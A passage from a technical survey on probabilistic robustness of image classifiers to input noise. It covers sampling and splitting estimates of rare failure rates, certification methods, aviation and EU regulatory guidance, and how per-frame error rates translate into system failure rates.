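Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that almost nobody knows the true perturbation distribution. They propose choosing a set of admissible distributions, all confined to the neighbourhood, and using the lowest PR that any of them gives. If three candidate distributions give a PR of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.95 at some input, its non-parametric PR is 0.95.

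The set can contain infinitely many distributions, so Wang and colleagues search it with a small neural network while the classifier stays fixed:

1. For each image, the small network outputs a mixture of several bell curves, seven in the main experiments. It can use the classifier's internal features for that image, the true label, both or neither.
2. The algorithm draws a perturbation of at most a few hundred numbers from the mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and squeezes every value into the range from −ε to ε.
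3. Training adjusts the small network to reduce the correct class's lead over its strongest rival.
4. After 50 passes through the training images, the algorithm draws new perturbations for the test images and counts how many the classifier gets right.

The table shows results for ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks at a radius of 16/255. The scores cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

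| Image set | PR, uniform | PR, Gaussian | Non-parametric estimate | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.21% | 95.28% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.48% | 86.51% | 58.65% | 0.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 95.17% | 92.26% | 53.20% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the failure rate under the learned distribution is five times the rate under Gaussian noise. The difference is smaller at smaller radii. At 4/255, the non-parametric estimate of probabilistic robustness (PR) is 96.77%, and the PR under uniform noise is 99.71%. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues report a non-parametric estimate of 95.59% and a Gaussian PR of 99.78%, so the model fails 20 times as often under the learned distribution. A model with a PR near 100% under one assumed distribution can therefore fail much more often under another.

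The estimate is less cautious than its name suggests because the search covers only mixtures of seven bell curves, which are part of the admissible set. Like accuracy under attack, it is an upper estimate, and the true minimum may be lower, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their results show that the search misses lower values. A distribution that can adapt to each image has more freedom than one that cannot, so its minimum PR should be no higher. Yet on CIFAR-10 the estimate was 84.17% with adaptation to the image and 73.25% without. It was lowest, at 64.88%, when the distribution depended only on the label. The table's 76.29%, for a distribution that depends on both the label and the image, is therefore at least 11 points above the true minimum.

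The learned distribution also does not describe a sensor. Wang and colleagues learn it from ordinary labelled images, not from measurements of noise. The search looks for the noise that disturbs the classifier most, and the versions that use the true label allow the noise to depend on whether the picture shows a cat or a lorry. Real sensor noise depends on brightness, but a sensor has no access to the label. The result is closer to a test against a weak attacker who must use some randomness.

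### Why the set must exclude some distributions

Wang and colleagues prove that the three measures always come in the same order, provided that the set includes the distribution used for ordinary PR:

strict robustness ≤ non-parametric PR ≤ ordinary PR.

Strict robustness scores 1 if every perturbation in the neighbourhood leaves the answer correct, and 0 otherwise. If the score is 1, every admissible distribution gives a PR of 1, so the first inequality holds. If the score is 0, it holds because a probability cannot be negative. The second inequality holds because the lowest value in a set cannot exceed any other value in it.

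With no restriction on the set, the first two measures are equal. If a single perturbation δ* makes the network fail, the unrestricted set includes the distribution that always produces δ*, and the PR under that distribution is 0. One adversarial example is therefore enough to fail the input, as under the strict standard. If the noise cannot depend on the image, the minimum over a whole test set is instead the accuracy under the single perturbation that fools the most images.

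Banning distributions that always produce the same perturbation does not solve the problem. If the failing perturbations fill a region, however small, a distribution spread evenly over that region also gives a PR of 0.

A stronger restriction starts from a measured distribution and allows no perturbation to be more than M times as likely as it is under that distribution. If the failure probability is P under the measured distribution, it is min(MP, 1) under the worst distribution allowed. This is the smoother penalty of Bungert and colleagues with ρ = 1/M. But M becomes enormous when images have many pixels. If the true Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 image is only 10% weaker than the measured noise, some perturbations are about 10^140 times as likely as the measured distribution implies, even though weaker noise would be harmless at a flat decision boundary.

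Limits on physical quantities are more useful. An engineer could admit every distribution whose amplification, read noise and correlation between pixels lie within ranges measured on a batch of cameras. The minimum PR over these distributions then allows for uncertainty about the noise but excludes noise tailored to the network's weak points. The ranges still have to be accurate. In the flat-boundary example, independent noise of 0.12 causes a failure about once in 65,000 draws. An engineer who assumed 0.10 would calculate a failure rate more than 50 times too low.

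## Estimating small failure probabilities

About three million random draws without a failure are enough to show that a network fails on fewer than one in a million noisy copies of an image, however large the image or the network. For much rarer failures, this test takes too long. Multilevel splitting can estimate their probability, but without a guarantee. Formulas can give a guarantee without sampling, but only for certain kinds of noise, and on larger networks only for very weak noise. Claims about all the inputs a network will receive also depend on how well the test inputs represent real ones.

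### Counting failures in random draws

Suppose a network misclassifies a fraction P of the noisy copies of an image. The chance that it misclassifies none of n independently sampled copies is (1 − P)ⁿ, which is about 5% when P = 3/n. If it misclassifies none of them, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that P is below about 3/n.

| Limit on the failure probability | Clean draws for 95% confidence | Clean draws for 99.9% confidence |
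|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6.9 billion |

The failure probability is how often noise causes the network to make an error, and the confidence describes the test used to bound it. If the true failure probability were one in a million or higher, three million draws would all succeed at most 5% of the time, so a test that requires them all to succeed has 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes a little more than twice as many draws, while lowering the limit on the failure probability by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

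The number of draws needed does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, because the calculation uses only whether each draw fails. A larger network only makes each draw slower. Exact verification becomes much harder as networks grow. Webb and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the number of units.

Sampling can still be slow when the limit is very low. In experiments by Webb and colleagues, five million draws took about an hour on an image classifier with two million parameters. At that speed, testing one image would take 36 minutes for a limit of one in a million and 25 days for one in a billion.

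Small samples can also mislead. Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image to calculate ProbAcc(0.01), so an image passed if at most one draw failed. An image with a true failure probability of 2% would pass this test 40% of the time. Even if none of the 100 draws fails, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 3%. Averages over thousands of test images are much more reliable than the result for any single image.

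Testing many images separately makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. If 1,000 images each had a failure probability of exactly one in a million, about 50 would pass a test at 95% confidence. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 at once, an engineer needs about 9.9 million draws without a failure for each image.

### Multilevel splitting

A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure probability. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million draws. Webb and colleagues reduce the number of draws with adaptive multilevel splitting, a method from rare-event statistics. It uses the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, which is positive when the network is right. Noise that nearly causes an error makes this difference smaller, so the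 difference can guide the search for failures.

1. Draw N random perturbations, say 10,000, and calculate the lead for each.
2. Find the level that separates the lowest tenth of the leads from the rest. The probability of reaching this level is about 0.1.
3. Keep the 1,000 perturbations in the lowest tenth (the survivors) and discard the others. Copy survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
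4. Move every copy by a series of M small random steps. Reject any step that takes the lead back above the level, and accept or reject the others so that the copies keep following the perturbation distribution. This spreads out the duplicates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new set until the level reaches zero, where the network makes an error.
6. Multiply the shares that survived at each level.

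In the example below, the lead is 10 on average and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.1.

| Level | Lead at or below | Share of the previous set | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 in a million |

Each share is a conditional probability, such as the chance that the lead is at most 5.1 given that it is at most 7.3. The product of the shares is the probability of failure. Every share is large enough to estimate well from 10,000 perturbations. If the copies at each level were fully independent, the final estimate would have a standard error of about 7%.

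With 1,000 steps per copy, this example takes about 50 million runs of the network, compared with about 185 million draws for plain sampling at the same precision. The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. A probability of one in a trillion needs twelve levels and about 110 million runs, while plain sampling would need over 90 trillion draws.

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that failures were possible in 172 of 500 cases and impossible in the other 328. Splitting found a failure in all 172 cases and in none of the others. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the rarest failures. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

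They then estimated failure probabilities for image classifiers, and the results matched plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. On the network with two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate. CIFAR-10 images needed more steps per copy than MNIST digits, which have about a quarter as many input values. The amount of computation splitting needs can therefore depend on the number of input values, unlike the number of draws in plain sampling.

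If the copies take too few steps, they stay close to the survivors they came from and do not represent all the perturbations below the level, which biases the estimate. Webb and colleagues found that more steps reduced this bias and that keeping more than a tenth of the samples at each level could increase it. Repeated runs may not reveal the problem, because they can all have the same bias.

Splitting can also miss a failing region if the lead stays high up to the region's edge. The perturbations near such a region look safe, so the algorithm discards them early and follows others whose leads are falling steadily. Comparisons with plain sampling cannot rule this out for very rare failures, because plain sampling doesn't find them either.

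The algorithm also needs a cut-off, because it would never finish if no failures existed. It stops and returns zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment the minimum was e^−250, or about 3 × 10^−109, which the algorithm reaches after about 109 levels. The failing region half as wide as the neighbourhood in each of 12,288 directions would need about 3,700 levels, so the algorithm would stop first and return zero. A result of zero therefore does not establish strict robustness. The algorithm returns a positive result only when it has found inputs that the network misclassifies, which proves that failures exist.

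Mangal and colleagues propose a different way to concentrate on failures, using importance sampling. Their algorithm first calculates a region that contains every possible failure, then samples mostly from that region and corrects the estimate to account for the uneven sampling. Suppose the region contains one in 1,000 perturbations and 0.2% of the draws from it fail. The overall failure probability is then two in a million, and the engineer needs only about a thousandth as many draws as when sampling from all perturbations. However, Webb and colleagues warn that importance sampling works poorly in high dimensions.

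### Bounds from a worst-case calculation

PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, gives a bound without drawing any samples. The worst-case proof that it reuses finds a linear function that lies below the lead throughout the neighbourhood:

lead at x + δ ≥ m + A₁δ₁ + A₂δ₂ + … + A_dδ_d.

Here m is the value of the linear function at x, and the weights Aᵢ limit how much each input value can reduce the lead. An attacker who can change every value by ε can lower the right-hand side by ε(|A₁| + … + |A_d|), so m must exceed this amount to prove strict robustness. Random changes partly cancel out. If they are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε, the probability of failure is at most

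exp(−m² / (2ε²(A₁² + … + A_d²))).

Suppose all 3,072 weights of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size A. The strict proof then requires m to exceed 3,072εA, while a failure probability of 0.01% requires only about 238εA. If the linear function stayed the same, PROVEN could therefore certify noise about 13 times as large. (The formula covers one rival class at a time. With ten classes, the engineer has to add the bounds for the nine rivals.)

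The actual gains are much smaller. The table shows averages over ten test images for fully connected networks.

| Image set and network | Strict ε | ε at 99.99% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 76.1% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% |

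The linear function is the main obstacle because it has to hold throughout the neighbourhood, even at points that random noise never reaches, so it becomes looser as ε grows. Accepting more failures hardly helps. For the seven-layer network, lowering the guaranteed probability of a correct answer from 99.99% to 5% raises ε only from 0.00209 to 0.00210. Both values are about half a grey level, which is too little for most camera noise.

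The description of this experiment is also somewhat unclear about what the figures mean. Weng and colleagues write that they limited the noise to the strict ε, but the strict proof already rules out every failure at that level. The gains are useful only if the noise can reach the larger ε, which the formula allows.

Weng and colleagues also give a version for Gaussian noise, which can be correlated between pixels if the engineer knows the correlations. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, they restrict its standard deviation to at most a third of ε, which keeps 99.7% of the changes to any one value inside the neighbourhood. But with independent noise at that maximum, all 3,072 values in an image stay inside on only about one draw in 4,000. The linear function is not guaranteed to hold on the other draws, so the Gaussian version is an approximation rather than a proof.

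PROVEN describes its results as having "99.99% confidence", but this figure is the probability that noise leaves the answer correct, not confidence in the statistical sense. The bound doesn't rely on a random sample, which could be unlucky, so it is certain if the noise meets the assumptions.

### Certificates from sampled outputs

Sampling avoids these restrictions on the noise. Anderson and Sojoudi's *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* presents a method that works for any network and any noise that can be sampled. The method runs the network on N noisy inputs and looks for a set that contains all N outputs and stays as far as possible from wrong answers. If N is large enough, the set will also contain nearly all future outputs, with high confidence.

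In the simplest case, the set is all leads above some threshold, and the best threshold is the lowest lead in the sample. If the lowest lead in 3,000 draws is 1.4, then with 95% confidence, at most one in 1,000 future draws will have a lead below 1.4. This takes as many draws as counting failures, but it also shows how close the network came to an error.

The choice of set matters when an engineer wants to know where the outputs lie as well as whether they are safe. Suppose the outputs form a line 10 units long, parallel to the boundary with another class and 1 unit away from it. The smallest ball around them has a radius of 5 and crosses the boundary, so it can't certify the network even though every output is correct. A flat ellipse around the same outputs could certify it. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore choose the set both to locate the outputs and to certify their safety, instead of finding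 the smallest set first.

The method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/q, where q is the allowed failure probability. A standard estimate of the failure rate to within ±q needs a number proportional to 1/q². If q is one in a million, the method needs on the order of millions of samples, while the standard estimate needs trillions. Anderson and Sojoudi report much tighter bounds than PROVEN on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, particularly under strong noise. This makes sense because their method measures what the network does on likely inputs and does not need a linear function that holds everywhere. However, their certificate has a small chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample.

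Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, combine sampling with the linear calculation. They run random inputs through the network to estimate the range of values at each unit. These ranges are narrower than those from strict methods, so they give tighter linear bounds. With at least 99% confidence, they certify an ε up to 3.62 times as large as strict methods do. They also get answers on some competition tasks where exact verification programs fail.

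They argue that the sampled ranges very probably cover every input in the neighbourhood, which would make the result close to a strict guarantee. This is hard to believe for images. If a unit adds up 3,072 input values, the largest change in a million uniform random draws is typically about 5% of the change an attacker could cause. The certificates are therefore better evidence about random noise than about attacks.

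### From one image to many

These methods examine one input at a time. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also draw the inputs at random. They estimate the share of inputs whose failure probability is at most a threshold t. This is quantile accuracy with t as the tolerance, except that they compare each answer with the network's answer before noise, so a character that the network always misreads counts as robust. They plot the share against t to get a cumulative robustness curve.

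Their inputs come from a program that generates handwritten characters in 50 classes, which provides as many new examples as they need. Running multilevel splitting on every character would take too long, so they use it only to correct a cheaper estimate:

1. Draw 200 perturbations of each character and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the lead.
2. Estimate the failure probability by assuming that the lead follows a bell curve. A mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.1 give about one in a million, as in the splitting example.
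3. Run multilevel splitting on 20 to 60 of the characters.
4. Fit a line that relates the logarithms of the two estimates, and use it to correct the estimates for the remaining characters.

The correction matters because small errors in the estimated standard deviation have large effects on estimated probabilities far from the mean. With 200 draws, the estimate is typically off by about 5%. If the true standard deviation is 5% higher than the estimate, a failure probability estimated at one in a million is actually three in a million, and one estimated at 10^−15 is actually 2 × 10^−14.

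The table shows the estimated share of robust characters at three thresholds, with the standard deviation over 30 repetitions in brackets. Each method had about two hours per repetition.

| Method | Characters | t = 10^−5 | t = 10^−10 | t = 10^−15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 96.7% (4.5) | No failures found | No failures found |
| Splitting only | 70 | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
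| Combined method | 800 | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

Plain sampling used 100,000 perturbations per character. This is too few even for the first threshold, because 100,000 draws without a failure only show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3 × 10^−5.

The combined method is much more consistent than the others, but its results could still be inaccurate because they inherit any bias in splitting and depend on the fitted line. Li and colleagues present the work as a way to certify networks with a stated error and confidence. That guarantee holds for plain sampling when each verdict on a character is correct, but the faster method has no comparable proof. The results also apply only to generated characters and uniform noise. Under the bell-curve assumption, 10% stronger noise would make a failure probability of 10^−15 about 260 times higher, so the estimates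 in the last column require a far more exact noise model than sensor measurements can supply.

### Strict checks on a random sample of inputs

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, allow exceptions among inputs rather than among perturbations. They draw a large sample of inputs and use either an attack or a proof program to search for the nearest point to each one where the network's answer changes. They also record the probability that the network assigns to its answer, because they expect answers with higher probability to be more robust.

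From this sample they build a lookup table. If the smallest distance among all inputs with an assigned probability of at least 0.95 is 0.01, a new image with a probability of 0.95 gets a radius of 0.01. The guarantee has to hold for every entry in the table, so the sample must include at least one example of every kind of exception that is not very rare. Mathematicians call such a sample an ε-net, where ε is a probability, not a radius.

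The method reduces each input to two numbers, the distance and the assigned probability. An exception to a table entry is an input with a large enough probability and too small a distance, so the exceptions to any entry form a corner of a two-dimensional plot. This is why the required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the network. Leaving out a negligible term, the sample size s has to satisfy

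s ≥ (2 / (a · ln 2)) · (ln(1/b) + 2 · ln(2s)),

where a is the smallest share of inputs that the sample must not miss and b is the chance that it misses such a share. With a = 0.0001 and b = 0.005, s is 989,534. Testing a single table entry at the same a with 99% confidence would take only about 46,000 clean inputs. The rest of the sample pays for being able to choose any entry afterwards.

With these settings, the guarantee has three parts:

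- The overall confidence is 99%. This is the chance that the sample was good enough for all the statements in the table to hold.
- For each table entry, fewer than 0.01% of all inputs are exceptions.
- Among inputs that reach the entry's assigned probability, fewer than 1% are exceptions. This limit is weaker because as few as 1% of all inputs may be in the group.

The guarantee does not give a failure probability under noise. It concerns the distance from each input to the nearest point where the answer changes, which random noise may practically never reach. It also does not cover whether the answer is correct. As with strict robust accuracy, an attack can overstate the distance and a proof program can understate it. Proofs also take longer, so Blohm and colleagues used only 31,635 inputs for the proof program and accepted exceptions of up to 5% within a group.

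Tests of the guarantees covered 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters. In 211 of 230 runs, separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 runs were 8% of the total, more than the 1% the confidence level would suggest, although the test sets were too small to measure violations exactly. Many of the exceptions came from particular splits of the data.

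A likely reason is that the inputs were not independent. Each was a held-out training image with added Gaussian noise. CIFAR-10 provides only 10,000 such images, so the sample contained about 99 noisy copies of each, and these copies provide little information about photographs outside the set.

Blohm and colleagues also prove how the guarantee weakens when the test inputs follow a different distribution from the real ones. If the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the two, the limit of 1% within a group becomes

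(0.0001 + Λ) / (0.01 − Λ).

A difference of only 0.1 percentage points raises the limit to 12%, and a difference of 0.5 points raises it above 100%, which makes it uninformative. The difference between noisy copies of 10,000 photographs and all the photographs a camera might take is surely much larger. In these conditions, the encouraging test results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

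### Robustness curves

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure how a network's average error grows with input noise. They add Gaussian noise to a whole test set many times and average the error each time. For classifiers, the error is a Brier score, which is 0 for a certain and correct answer and 1 for a certain and wrong one. They then divide the 95th percentile of these averages by the error without noise and plot the ratio against the noise strength.

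As noise increases, errors grow slowly at first, then quickly, and level off once the noise obscures the useful information. Noise strength is measured in standard deviations of each input feature. With noise on every pixel, the error of an MNIST network doubles at a strength of 0.15. For a network that diagnoses breast cancer, it doubles at 0.30, and for one that diagnoses heart disease, it has not quite doubled at 1.

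Dividing by the error without noise favours networks that were less accurate to begin with. The heart disease network has a Brier score of 0.106 without noise, nearly eight times the MNIST network's 0.014. When noise has doubled the MNIST network's error, that error is still only about a quarter of the heart disease network's error without noise.

Levene and Harris also rank their five data sets with an index that compares the shapes of the curves but ignores their heights. The network that predicts cancer deaths ranks first, although its error doubles at a noise strength of 0.05, lower than for any other network. The heart disease network ranks fourth, although its error grows the least. The original curves therefore show how much damage noise does better than the index.

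The 95% level applies to the average error over one test set, not to the failure probability of any input. Like mean PR, this average can be the same whether many inputs have small errors or a few have large ones.

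## Whether probabilistic robustness is enough for deployment

The argument for deploying a network that is only probabilistically robust has four premises: many systems face random disturbances but no attacker, safety engineers accept small failure rates, engineers can convert a failure probability per image into a failure rate for the whole system, and the gain in accuracy is worth more than the lost protection. The premises about attackers and accuracy hold for many systems, though not for every camera in a public place. Safety engineers accept failures, but at rates far below the tolerances researchers use. The premise about converting failure rates is the weakest, because errors often last from one frame to the next.

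### Systems with no attacker

Zhao links strict robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety, and thinks worst-case tests are often unnecessary where nobody is trying to cause errors. This is plausible for a camera inside a closed factory or on an underwater vehicle, but less so for a car, because anyone can tamper with a road sign.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues used a search to decide where to put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, then filmed it from a moving car. The network classified the sign as a speed limit of 45 in 84.8% of the video frames they tested. Sensor noise would practically never produce such a pattern, so high probabilistic robustness gives no protection against it.

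The sticker attack shows that some perception systems have to deal with attackers, but strict robustness at the usual radius would not guarantee protection either. A black sticker on a red sign changes some pixel values by more than 100 grey levels, while researchers typically train against changes of up to 8.

A system can also reach its worst inputs without an attacker, because a controller's decisions affect what its camera records next. If a network steers slightly off course, the next image shows the road from an unusual angle, which makes another mistake more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell documented this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), with a program that learned to steer in a racing game by copying a human player. The program kept falling off the track, and training it on more of the human's laps did not help,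 because the human rarely got into the positions that the program's mistakes led to. The researchers then let the program drive while the human supplied the correct steering for the images it encountered, and after 15 rounds of this training it no longer fell off.

A failure probability measured on ordinary pictures can hide the effect of one mistake leading to others. Suppose a controller makes a mistake on one in 10,000 ordinary pictures. If it always recovers at once, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes over 1,000 steps. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 48.

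Strict robustness around ordinary pictures would not prevent this, because the unusual views lie far outside the neighbourhoods it covers. Engineers have to test the network while it controls the vehicle, as *SAVER* did with a taxiing Cessna.

### Failure rates in safety engineering

Some safety systems act only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Engineers measure these by the probability of failure per demand. Others, such as flight control software, run continuously, and engineers usually measure them by failures per hour. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets for both measures at four safety integrity levels (SILs).

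| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

In civil aviation, the usual limit for failures that could destroy a large aircraft is about one per billion flight hours. European and American rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can have this result. A network whose error alone could crash an aircraft would therefore be unacceptable at any PR below 1.

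Zhang and Sun cite aviation as evidence that safety certification accepts a failure probability above zero. Certification does accept one, but the tolerances they list from research on probabilistic robustness range from 1% to 50%. A failure probability of 1% per demand meets only safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest level, and 50% meets none.

Another difficulty is that IEC 61508 applies its numerical calculations to hardware that fails at random. It treats software mistakes as systematic failures, because the same input produces the same mistake every time, and controls them through requirements on how developers work. Zhao names both IEC 61508 and the aviation software standard DO-178C as sources of acceptable risk thresholds, but DO-178C sets development requirements according to the severity of a failure and contains no failure rates for software.

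A trained network can fail both randomly and systematically. It always gives the same answer for the same pixel values, but sensor noise changes those values randomly, so failures due to noise have a meaningful rate. If the network gets a scene wrong even without noise, the mistake is systematic and will recur whenever the scene does.

Meeting a numerical target may also not be enough. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes several principles that regulators use to decide what risk is acceptable. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which depends on the cost and effort of reducing it further. Under the British principle, if engineers know of an adversarial example and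 could easily remove it, they can't ignore it just because noise would rarely produce it.

### What current guidance requires

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets separate objectives for stability and robustness in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. For stability, developers should test the trained network under expected input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, across all its intended operating conditions. For robustness, they should test it in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs unlike its training data, and on "adversarial" cases. EASA suggests using optimisation programs to imitate an adversary, then retraining the network on the inputs they find, which is a form of adversarial training.

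Neither objective sets a numerical tolerance or requires a proof for every neighbourhood. EASA calls formal methods promising but says they appear limited to local evaluations. Developers should repeat both kinds of test after converting the network to run on aircraft hardware, but the tests suggested for that stage no longer include adversarial cases.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules, with a proposal on AI trustworthiness that responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply the general framework to each area of aviation, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards these more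 specific requirements.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks also covers both kinds of evidence. Part 1 (2021) divides assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which can prove that an answer stays the same throughout a stated region. The series describes how to assess robustness but leaves users to set the required level. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity.

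For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats unintentional faults separately from deliberate attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match the errors and faults in Article 15(4) with noise and shifts in the data. Article 15(5) covers attacks and names adversarial examples.

The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to unintentional errors, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the standard for errors is stricter because providers have more control over accidental causes than over attackers. A provider that could easily reduce failures under noise may therefore have to do so, even if its network already meets the chosen tolerance. The Act does allow some residual risk, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that it does not require complex models to resist every attack.

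Article 15 therefore requires neither strict robustness nor a particular level of PR. But a provider who relies on PR alone would have to show that attacks are not a relevant risk, or deal with them elsewhere in the system. The Act allows the second option because it regulates whole systems and counts backup plans towards robustness.

The Article now applies directly to fewer systems. The EU Council gave final approval to changes in the AI rules in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Ståhl and Romani explain that machinery is no longer under the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and that the Commission has until August 2028 to move the safeguards into machinery law (*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, 2026). Their example is a forklift whose AI-operated emergency brake fails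 to recognise a person. Cars and aircraft were already in a similar position, because the Act's requirements apply to them through vehicle and aviation law.

### From wrong frames to failures per hour

A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A network with a 1% chance of getting each frame wrong makes about 1,080 errors an hour. If every wrong frame counts as a dangerous failure, this is about 100 million times the highest rate allowed at SIL 1.

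Most systems would combine several frames before acting. Suppose the system takes a majority vote over each group of frames, and the vote is wrong if more than half of the frames are. With five frames and independent errors, at least three have to be wrong. The probability is about

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. The table shows how much depends on independence. In the last column, a group's frames are either all right or all wrong.

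| Frames per vote | Votes per hour | Wrong votes per hour, independent errors | Wrong votes per hour, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| 5 | 21,600 | 0.21 | 216 |
| 9 | 12,000 | 0.00015 | 120 |
| 15 | 7,200 | 0.000000004 | 72 |

Voting over half a second of video is enough to reach the SIL 4 range if errors are independent across frames. If the frames share errors, each vote is still wrong 1% of the time, and the number of wrong votes falls only because the system votes less often.

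Even a small share of lasting errors makes wrong votes far more common than calculated. Suppose one error in 100 has a cause that persists for the whole half-second. A lasting error then affects one vote in 10,000, which gives 0.72 wrong votes an hour, more than 100 million times the rate for independent errors.

Shot noise changes with every frame, but dirt on the lens and fixed differences between pixels persist, and the scene itself changes little from one frame to the next. Suppose one network misclassifies 1% of the noisy frames of every scene, while another misclassifies every frame of 1% of scenes and no frames of the others. Both have a mean PR of 0.99. Voting across frames removes nearly all of the first network's errors but none of the second's. ProbAcc(0.01) is 100% for the first network and 99% for the second, which loses the 1% of scenes it always misclassifies.

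Real networks make many errors that persist across frames. In PRBench, a ResNet-18 trained with uniform noise misclassifies about 6.7% of CIFAR-10 images under small perturbations and 5.8% without any. Most of its errors therefore come from the image rather than the noise, and more frames of the same scene would correct few of them. Voting across frames is also a poor defence against stickers on a road sign, because the stickers stay in place.

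A wrong vote does not always cause an accident. Dong and colleagues use fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine to cause an accident. In their study of an underwater inspection vehicle, a misclassified object can bring the vehicle too close to a pipeline or cable, and acoustic guidance is one of the safeguards. Suppose five-frame votes are wrong 0.21 times an hour and the backup misses one danger in 1,000. Both would then fail together about once in 4,700 hours, which is still 20 times too often for SIL 1. This calculation assumes that errors are independent across frames and that the backup fails independently of the vote.

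Zhao describes how to get from a network's probabilistic robustness to a claim about the whole system as an open research question. The calculation depends on each system's design, and engineers also have to carry the uncertainty in every estimate through to the final figure.

### How often each kind of input occurs

A system's failure rate also depends on where people use it. Its operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in use. The table gives an invented example of one network in two vehicles.

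| Conditions | Frames misclassified | Share of use, commuter's car | Share of use, night delivery van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 90% | 10% |
| Night | 2% | 9% | 85% |
| Tunnel | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| **Overall** | | **0.47%** | **2.71%** |

The network fails almost six times as often in the van as in the car. Tunnels make up 1% of the car's driving but cause more than 40% of its errors.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, turn this idea into a method for estimating the probability that a network misclassifies its next input:

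1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells that are smaller than the distance between classes, so that each cell should have only one true label.
2. Estimate how often inputs will fall into each cell by placing a smooth bump around every known input and adding the bumps together.
3. Draw random inputs in each cell and measure the share that the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by the probability of landing in it, and add up the results.

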